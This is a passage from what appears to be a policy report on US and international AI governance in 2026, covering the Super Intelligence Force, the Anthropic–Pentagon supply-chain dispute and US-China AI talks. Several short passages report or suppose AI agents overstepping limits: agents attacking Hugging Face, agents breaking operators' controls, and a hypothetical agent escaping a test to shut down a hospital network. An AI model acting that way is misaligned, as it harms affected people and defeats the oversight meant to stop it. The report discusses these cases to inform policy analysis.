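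On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer are also among its leaders. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from a conservative news site, gives the Force 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should have in regulating AI. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas:

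- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that could be civilian or military
- control of models and accountability for them

This list covers more than the NSA's test does. But the Force must also keep America ahead, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that lets it enforce the accord. Clayton, who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, has compared its task to that of financial regulators, who worked out risk models with companies. A large difference, which the comparison leaves out, is that financial regulators can fine a bank that ignores the results.

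Members of the Force met the six companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House says they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter other systems unexpectedly |
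| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can use the dates to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether the company's standards are any good. The auditors may also start work a month before there are standards to audit against. If the Force's 120 days began on 4 October, its report is due on 1 February, the day after the last deadline. The Force would have to advise on regulation with almost no evidence of whether the companies had kept their commitments.

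Accidents during training and testing also expose a gap in Executive Order 14409, which offers the government a look at a model shortly before partners get it. A review at that stage could have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Treasury in August to consider more oversight of unreleased models, partly to protect American AI from foreign adversaries, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). On 16 October the NSA and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they cover cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks its operator's rules or controls. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents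 will often find weaknesses in their controls, and to build ways to stop the agents quickly.

### The European Union's public criteria

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also singles out the most capable models, but it is an ordinary product law with public rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models using criteria in an annex to the law.

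| | Order 14409 | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a classified level of cyber ability | Those of six companies | Those above a compute threshold, or designated by the Commission |
| **Who can read the criteria** | The government and those it chooses to inform | Anyone, though the accord is one page long | Anyone |
| **What developers do** | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Promise internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Must test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights |
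| **If they refuse** | No penalty in the order itself | No legal penalty | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. The European rules are compulsory, but they don't require a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

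The EU can publish its main criterion, the number of operations used to train a model, because knowing it doesn't help an attacker. But that number is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on a larger model's answers might be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold, while a huge model trained mostly on old novels would exceed it. The NSA tests for the dangerous ability directly, which is better in principle but harder to do in public. The US government could keep its test questions secret and still copy the EU's notice period, right to object and list of models.

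The European law also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU member states wanted to keep control of those matters. If a company sells a system to both a hospital and an intelligence agency, the act covers only the hospital's use, and European citizens may never learn what rules govern the agency's.

### The effect on safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of national security lowers safety standards. Engineers judge nuclear and defence systems against established thresholds for acceptable risk, but no government has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations instead use vaguer standards of their own, shaped by a supposed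 arms race and by speculation about human extinction. They argue that this speeds up military use of AI and weakens protection against failure.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees more promise in the June order. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, and that such a benchmark is a firmer basis for review than Biden's 2023 order provided. On this view, fear of cyberattacks persuaded an administration opposed to regulation to lay the groundwork for it. Federal testing of AI models predates the order, since CAISI was already signing agreements with developers, but the order set up the first federal procedure for deciding which models the government should examine before release.

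The two arguments are partly compatible, because different security claims have pushed policy in different directions. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, after campaigning against it as a brake on innovation, and then cited competition with China to attack state laws. Both moves support AI Now's argument. After Mythos Preview's capabilities were demonstrated, the claim that frontier AI is dangerous brought back some oversight. A wish to speed up AI development does not easily explain the June order or the ten practices. The EU regulated the same companies without calling AI a security matter, but there is little sign that this administration would have done so.

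The restored oversight is narrower than before, however. A model that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race, or misreads hospital scans, could still pass the NSA's test. State laws deal with these harms, but the administration has tried to weaken some of those laws without offering a federal replacement. The security argument has therefore brought some protection against hackers but has mostly hurt people worried about unfair software.

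AI Now's point about thresholds also applies to the new measures. The NSA's threshold sets how capable a model must be to get special attention, but no test score or failure rate counts as too dangerous for release. A drug regulator, by contrast, can refuse a medicine that harms too many patients. Under the ten voluntary practices, developers should start or resume risky training only when their own leaders are satisfied, and under the accord, companies set their own minimum standards. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend a risk level at which a release must wait, but El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some of the companies have asked for it.

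## State control over AI companies

President Trump rejects federal regulation of AI, but in February 2026 he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, replied that no company may decide how the armed forces fight. The dependence claim usually concerns foreign suppliers, but here the Pentagon was worried about depending on an American one.

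### What US law allows

Federal officials have several ways to gain a say over a model or its maker. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the state gets | What US law requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms** | Whatever uses the company agrees to | Consent on both sides |
| **Testing access** | A look at a model before release | The developer's consent, under Executive Order 14409 |
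| **Supply-chain risk designation** | Removal of the supplier from defence work, even as a subcontractor | A written finding of risk, a finding that milder measures will not do, and notice to Congress |
| **Compulsory production order** | Delivery ahead of other customers | A presidential finding that national defence needs it |
| **Part ownership** | Votes, a board seat or a veto, depending on the shares | A willing seller, and money or authority from Congress |
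| **Nationalization** | Full control | An act of Congress and fair payment |

Compulsory orders rest on the Defense Production Act, most of which lapses unless Congress renews it every few years. The act suits goods such as gas turbines, where the government wants the same product as other buyers but sooner. It is less clear whether the government could use the act to make a developer drop its terms of use. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are regular terms. The government could answer that the limits exist only in the contract and that it wants the same model Anthropic already sells.

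The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by turning $8.9 billion of promised grants into shares. The same stake in Anthropic would cost about $150 billion, based on the offer price when the company joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government could spend less by asking for control in exchange for a permit. In June 2025 it got a "golden share" in US Steel, with a veto over some decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company.

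Nationalizing an AI developer requires an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. A president who took over an AI developer without a new law would face the same objection.

### How the dispute began

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the mostly undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military customers, who could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

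In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He also called for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. These two aims conflict if the maker of one of the best models won't accept the term.

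Anthropic's Dario Amodei had different reasons for restricting autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection would weaken as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and this concern would grow with better models. For example, an agency can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them to show where people go and whom they meet.

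Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought that limits stricter than the law amounted to a veto over operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports identifying the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

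On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his declaration would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to write its payroll software. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

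Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because one of the laws requires disputes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

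| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2011 law on sensitive defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Bad motive needed?** | Yes | No, according to two of the three judges |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
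| **Lack of advance notice** | Violated due process | Justified by urgency, and harmless |
| **Result** | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the evidence of danger very thin. Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on military systems. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before they use it. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later his second statement mentioned only the risk from updates. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

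The majority in Washington relied on the risk from updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is the strongest version of the Pentagon's argument. A copy of Claude keeps working, but it loses much of its value as newer models appear, so the military depends on the next version from a company whose leaders it distrusts. But this dependence builds up over months, so the military has time to test the new version or change supplier. It would also depend in the same way on any other developer of closed models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

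Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" meant deliberate deception because it appeared in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and risking a designation.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the conflict between the rulings, but not the disagreement about why the Pentagon acted. The courts may have disagreed about that partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had Trump's order and the ban on all trade with defence contractors before her, while the judges in Washington were reviewing only the narrower exclusion of Claude from defence systems. That exclusion is a fairly natural response to failed negotiations, but the trade ban and Hegseth's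 public complaints of "arrogance and betrayal" are not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to rehear this one, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

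At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether these requirements also cover a contractor's own office work will depend on the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

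Michael said on television on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic had insisted on keeping two restrictions, which are much narrower than those bans. Either the company's terms are stricter than they appear in the court record, or Michael was describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

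### Who should set the terms

The Pentagon's supporters make the democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

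The democratic argument is a good one against letting a supplier decide case by case, as the offer of exceptions by telephone would have allowed, but it is weaker against fixed limits that both sides know before they sign. It also assumes that the law already reflects what voters want. Congress has passed no general law on AI surveillance, and the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are a departmental directive that the secretary can rewrite. A term that allows "all lawful uses" therefore leaves many decisions to the department. If Congress set the limits, Anthropic would have much less reason to write its own, and the democratic argument against the company would be much stronger.

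Neither side denies that a supplier may refuse. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to one. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, and other companies took over the work. Lawfare argues that ordinary procurement law already gave the government what it needed in Anthropic's case. Officials could have ended the contracts, told particular contractors not to use Anthropic, or in an extreme case barred it through the normal procedure, which gives a company a hearing.

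A refusal is harder to accept when nobody else can do the work. If Anthropic alone had a model that could find certain software flaws, its terms would in effect limit American cyber defence. The state's claim is strongest then, and a compulsory order, with compensation and court review, fits the situation better than a designation, because an order would get the military the model that a designation takes away. Hegseth threatened both in the same meeting, which Lin considered inconsistent. A supplier can be both essential and risky, as European governments say of American cloud companies, but a department that believed this would normally look for a replacement before cutting the supplier off.

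The dispute gives some support to the claim that punishing a domestic supplier weakens the state, because officials evidently found Anthropic's models hard to give up. The military used them in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around April, while the Pentagon was in court defending its view that the company was a danger.

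The damage to Anthropic is less clear. The company told the court that if the wider ban came back, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Yet it raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November, more than any company before it. This suggests that a large developer can survive without the Pentagon, though a start-up with one big government customer probably could not. It doesn't prove that the ban was harmless, because Lin had blocked most of it since March.

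The ruling may affect other suppliers. Four technology trade associations and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk. No major developer is known to have left defence work because of the ruling, but the effect on suppliers that stay may matter more. Michael's memo counted an executive's question about an operation as a sign of hostility, so a supplier that notices its model failing in the field now has a reason not to report it.

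### Proposals for a government-led project

Some people want the state to do more than buy models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give their orders the highest defence priority rating, but it did not propose that the government take over any company. In the same year Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

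In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis used the term *soft nationalization* for a more gradual process, in which the state leaves companies' shares in private ownership but gains control through contracts, security rules, export law and oversight of research. By December 2026 the US government had used several of these tools, though with no sign of an overall plan. The Pentagon was trying to get a model with fewer limits, while the Commerce Department's export order in June took two models off the market.

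American companies now race each other as well as China. A single project would leave fewer competitors, which usually means less risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A government could also guard model weights with methods that companies can't use, such as background checks by its intelligence services. But the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies, and putting the best work in one place would give a rival one obvious target.

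**Concentration of power** is the most serious objection. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term, the public learned that the government had demanded it, and two courts examined the reasons. In a single classified project, only individual employees could refuse, and the law might forbid them to say why. A president could then use the country's most capable model for surveillance with little outside resistance. Private control has a similar danger if one company pulls far ahead, so this is a reason to prefer several developers and strong oversight to any single owner. Congress could require protections such as inspectors with full access and a ban on domestic uses, but these would have to operate in secret, so the public couldn't tell whether they were working.

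**Loss of talent** would depend on how much of the work was secret, because a security clearance normally requires US citizenship and many leading researchers in American laboratories were born abroad. Some Americans might leave too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. The government could keep more people by paying companies to do the work, as the commission proposed, but it would still depend on those companies.

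**The signal to rivals** is harder to judge. Chinese leaders may already assume that American laboratories work for the state, in which case they would learn little from a formal project. If they are undecided, the project would be strong evidence that Washington wants a decisive lead, and officials in Beijing who favour a Chinese project could cite it in support. Clear evidence that China had begun a state crash programme to build superintelligence would strengthen the commission's case.

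The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and private industry would never have paid for it. AI developers, by contrast, already raise enormous sums from investors. Buying Anthropic alone at its offer price would cost the government about $1.5 trillion, not including the cost of training new models. A government-led project would therefore almost certainly rely on contracts, and the government and the developers would have to settle again who sets the terms of each one.

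### How China steers its developers

China has not nationalised its leading developers either. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and investors can buy Alibaba's shares in New York. The state steers such companies with tools that partly resemble the American ones:

- **Approval.** Officials can delay a new model through the security assessment it must pass before release.
- **Legal duties.** The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.
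- **Presence inside the company.** Most large companies have a Communist Party committee. State-backed investors also hold stakes of about 1% in some units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and in ByteDance's case the stake came with a board seat.
- **Control over people.** In 2025 news organisations reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

These tools let Beijing act quickly against a company's commercial interest. For instance, it held back Nvidia's H200 chips although Chinese developers wanted them. The companies still have some influence because officials need their engineers and tax payments, but the companies bargain in private. None could openly refuse the military a lawful use and expect a court to support the refusal.

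Two share sales show the difference between China and the United States. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which was about to raise at least $34 billion. Anthropic criticised the Pentagon and sued it, and nine months after Hegseth's ban it completed the largest share sale in history. However, Anthropic had an injunction from a federal judge for most of that time, and without it the company might have fared more like Ant.

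## Effects on international coordination

Governments that treat AI as a national security matter still meet to discuss its risks. There are two opposing predictions about how the security label affects these meetings.

There are two opposing views of how treating frontier AI as a national security matter affects international coordination. The first is that it blocks cooperation. A government that sees AI as a means of dominating others will distrust its rival's proposals, classify its own test results and share its best technology only with allies, and the rival will then do the same. The second is that it makes cooperation possible, because rivals negotiate limits only on things they fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

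People who predict how treating frontier AI as a national security matter will affect international coordination often disagree about whether the issue is the danger AI poses or the advantage it gives a country over its rivals. Only the danger gives rivals a common interest in restraint. Testing these predictions therefore requires checking which of the two concerns governments were acting on each time they met.

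### Summits and testing institutes

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance which risks from their models would be intolerable. The Chinese company Zhipu was one of them, but the Chinese government signed neither of the statements that governments issued there.

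France broadened the agenda when it hosted the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned against heavy regulation. Britain complained that the statement didn't adequately address national security. That complaint doesn't fit the first prediction, since Britain might have signed a statement that covered security more fully.

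In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI and economic growth. It attracted so many signatories partly because it imposed no obligations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the delegates that his government rejected global governance of AI. He instead offered practical help, which according to the Atlantic Council included a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help partner countries use AI in public services.

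Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to examine foreign models and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The international network of these institutes, which China had never joined, later dropped "safety" from its name too.

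The American and British institutes kept working together after they were renamed. In July 2026 they jointly tested China's Kimi K3 and published the results, so the security label does not always lead to secrecy. But this was cooperation between two allies on a rival's model, and China's government was not involved. The classified American review could still end Britain's early access to new models.

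### Coalitions around each power

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India joined in February, the week it hosted the New Delhi summit.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would help poorer countries get AI and have a say in its rules. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Chinese state media claimed that this success had frightened Washington into seeking talks, but the two governments had agreed to talk in May, two months before the conference.

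These groups are looser than Cold War alliances. Singapore, for example, belongs to Pax Silica but builds its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen models. Pax Silica deals with supply, where the dependence claim matters most. A country can join it to get chips without agreeing to anything about model safety.

The United States and China have sometimes cooperated on AI by leaving out security issues. In 2024 each sponsored a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly and supported the other's. The resolutions covered only non-military AI and did not limit what a country may build.

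### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side complained that China misused AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. No second round followed. But that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The present US-China talks on AI began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said afterwards that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to SCMP (2026). The first session took place alongside trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also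 lead the trade talks, led the session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25–26 September** | Agreement after Xi's visit to Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
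| **23 October** | Remarks by Wang Yi, China's top diplomat | – | The two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" |
| **10 November** | Speech by Bessent | The dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" | – |
| **19 November** | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | Xi wants to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
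| **20 November** | Statements after the meeting | Bessent: no major military operation without a human; Trump: some joint safety mechanisms | Human control of AI, with no mention of limits on military systems |

The US and Chinese texts from September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and that Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The disagreement is harmless, but it is a reason for caution when one government describes what the other has accepted.

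China and the United States disagree more seriously about who should make the rules. Guo called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI, with the US-China dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports a similar position from Wang. Trump said in Shenzhen that his government would not permit global rules that control or stifle the technology, although he also called for care with its "bad elements" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

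Bessent's aims are more modest than Wang's. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, also wants the talks to turn to what developers must do before putting a system on the market.

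The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

#### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

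Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital network in Wuhan. For the channel to help, four things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. The company tells the US government.
3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing.
4. Beijing believes that it was an accident.

A company can take longer than expected to discover that its AI caused an incident. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but the company did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. Reporting the incident then requires a law or a dependable habit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on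 a threshold (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Better domestic regulation would therefore also help diplomacy. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, but Congress has not passed it.

The fourth step is the hardest. American intelligence agencies use the same companies' models, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a reported accident was an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim can't easily tell which has happened. Warning the victim before it has traced the intruder would be some evidence of good faith, but it would also reveal a weakness to a rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

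#### The understanding on military AI

Bessent described the understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He said competition would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, a commander could sign one order in the morning and let a machine choose 500 targets during the day.

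TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Unmonitored promises about weapons have a poor history. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for inspections, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme.

### Which prediction has done better

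So far the evidence supports a weak version of the second prediction. The United States and China signed a joint declaration at Bletchley, where the subject was catastrophic danger. They returned to talks, now about accidents, misuse and human control, soon after Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do to software. These talks have survived more hostility than the first prediction allows for. Washington announced its restrictions on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. Even so, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reported that the two leaders displayed close rapport.

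However, the second prediction is that fear will lead rivals to accept *limits*, and no binding limit exists. The first prediction explains this well. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will be slow to accept any limit on those laboratories. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

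The evidence for either prediction is very thin: a few declarations, a channel that may not be working yet, an unwritten understanding and six months of meetings. The timing doesn't prove that fear of AI brought the governments together. They were also extending a trade truce and planning tariff cuts, and trade negotiators are in charge of the AI dialogue, so it may be a by-product of a general wish for better relations. The Geneva talks of 2024 dealt with similar dangers and produced no results. Supporters of the second prediction can reply that governments were not yet frightened enough in 2024, but if they explain every failure this way, their prediction can't be refuted.

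### Calls to slow development

Some employees of several AI developers want governments to go much further than an incident channel. In a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked governments to control the speed of frontier development. The dispute about the letter centres on AI that does AI research, which could advance AI much faster than institutions can follow.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the theme in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

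- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- The companies coordinate the pace of progress.
- Governments cooperate globally.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. The second step, an agreement among competitors to slow down, probably needs government permission because it may break competition law. The third step requires China's cooperation.

Rivalry with China is the best reason for an international agreement to slow AI development, because a country that slows down alone loses some of its lead. Amodei's third step therefore covers cooperation between governments as well as American law.

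Rivalry with China is also the most common objection to an international agreement. China might sign and then cheat, or keep to the agreement and use the time to catch up. Trump's refusal to let rules stifle the technology partly reflects this fear. The objection is strongest against an agreement that nobody can verify, and weaker against a short delay before release, which ChinaTalk estimates would reduce the United States' lead only slightly.

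In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, mainly from the Institute for Progress, recommend extending the American lead in AI while preparing for a possible slowdown. They doubt that governments should slow development now, but want them to be able to do so later. If automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk, governments would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. They also recommend diplomacy and technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

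The plan is coherent, but its parts may conflict. Withholding chips to extend the US lead gives Beijing a reason to see talk of pacing as another way to hold China back. Withholding them also gives Washington leverage only if Beijing wants them. Beijing showed little interest in the H200, although it might bargain harder for newer chips.

An agreement to limit automated research would also be difficult to verify. An inspector can find a large data centre, but the computers inside look much the same whether the agents running on them are designing the next frontier model or writing payroll software. Inspectors would need access to company records or to the work itself, which neither government has offered the other.

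### Proposed institutions

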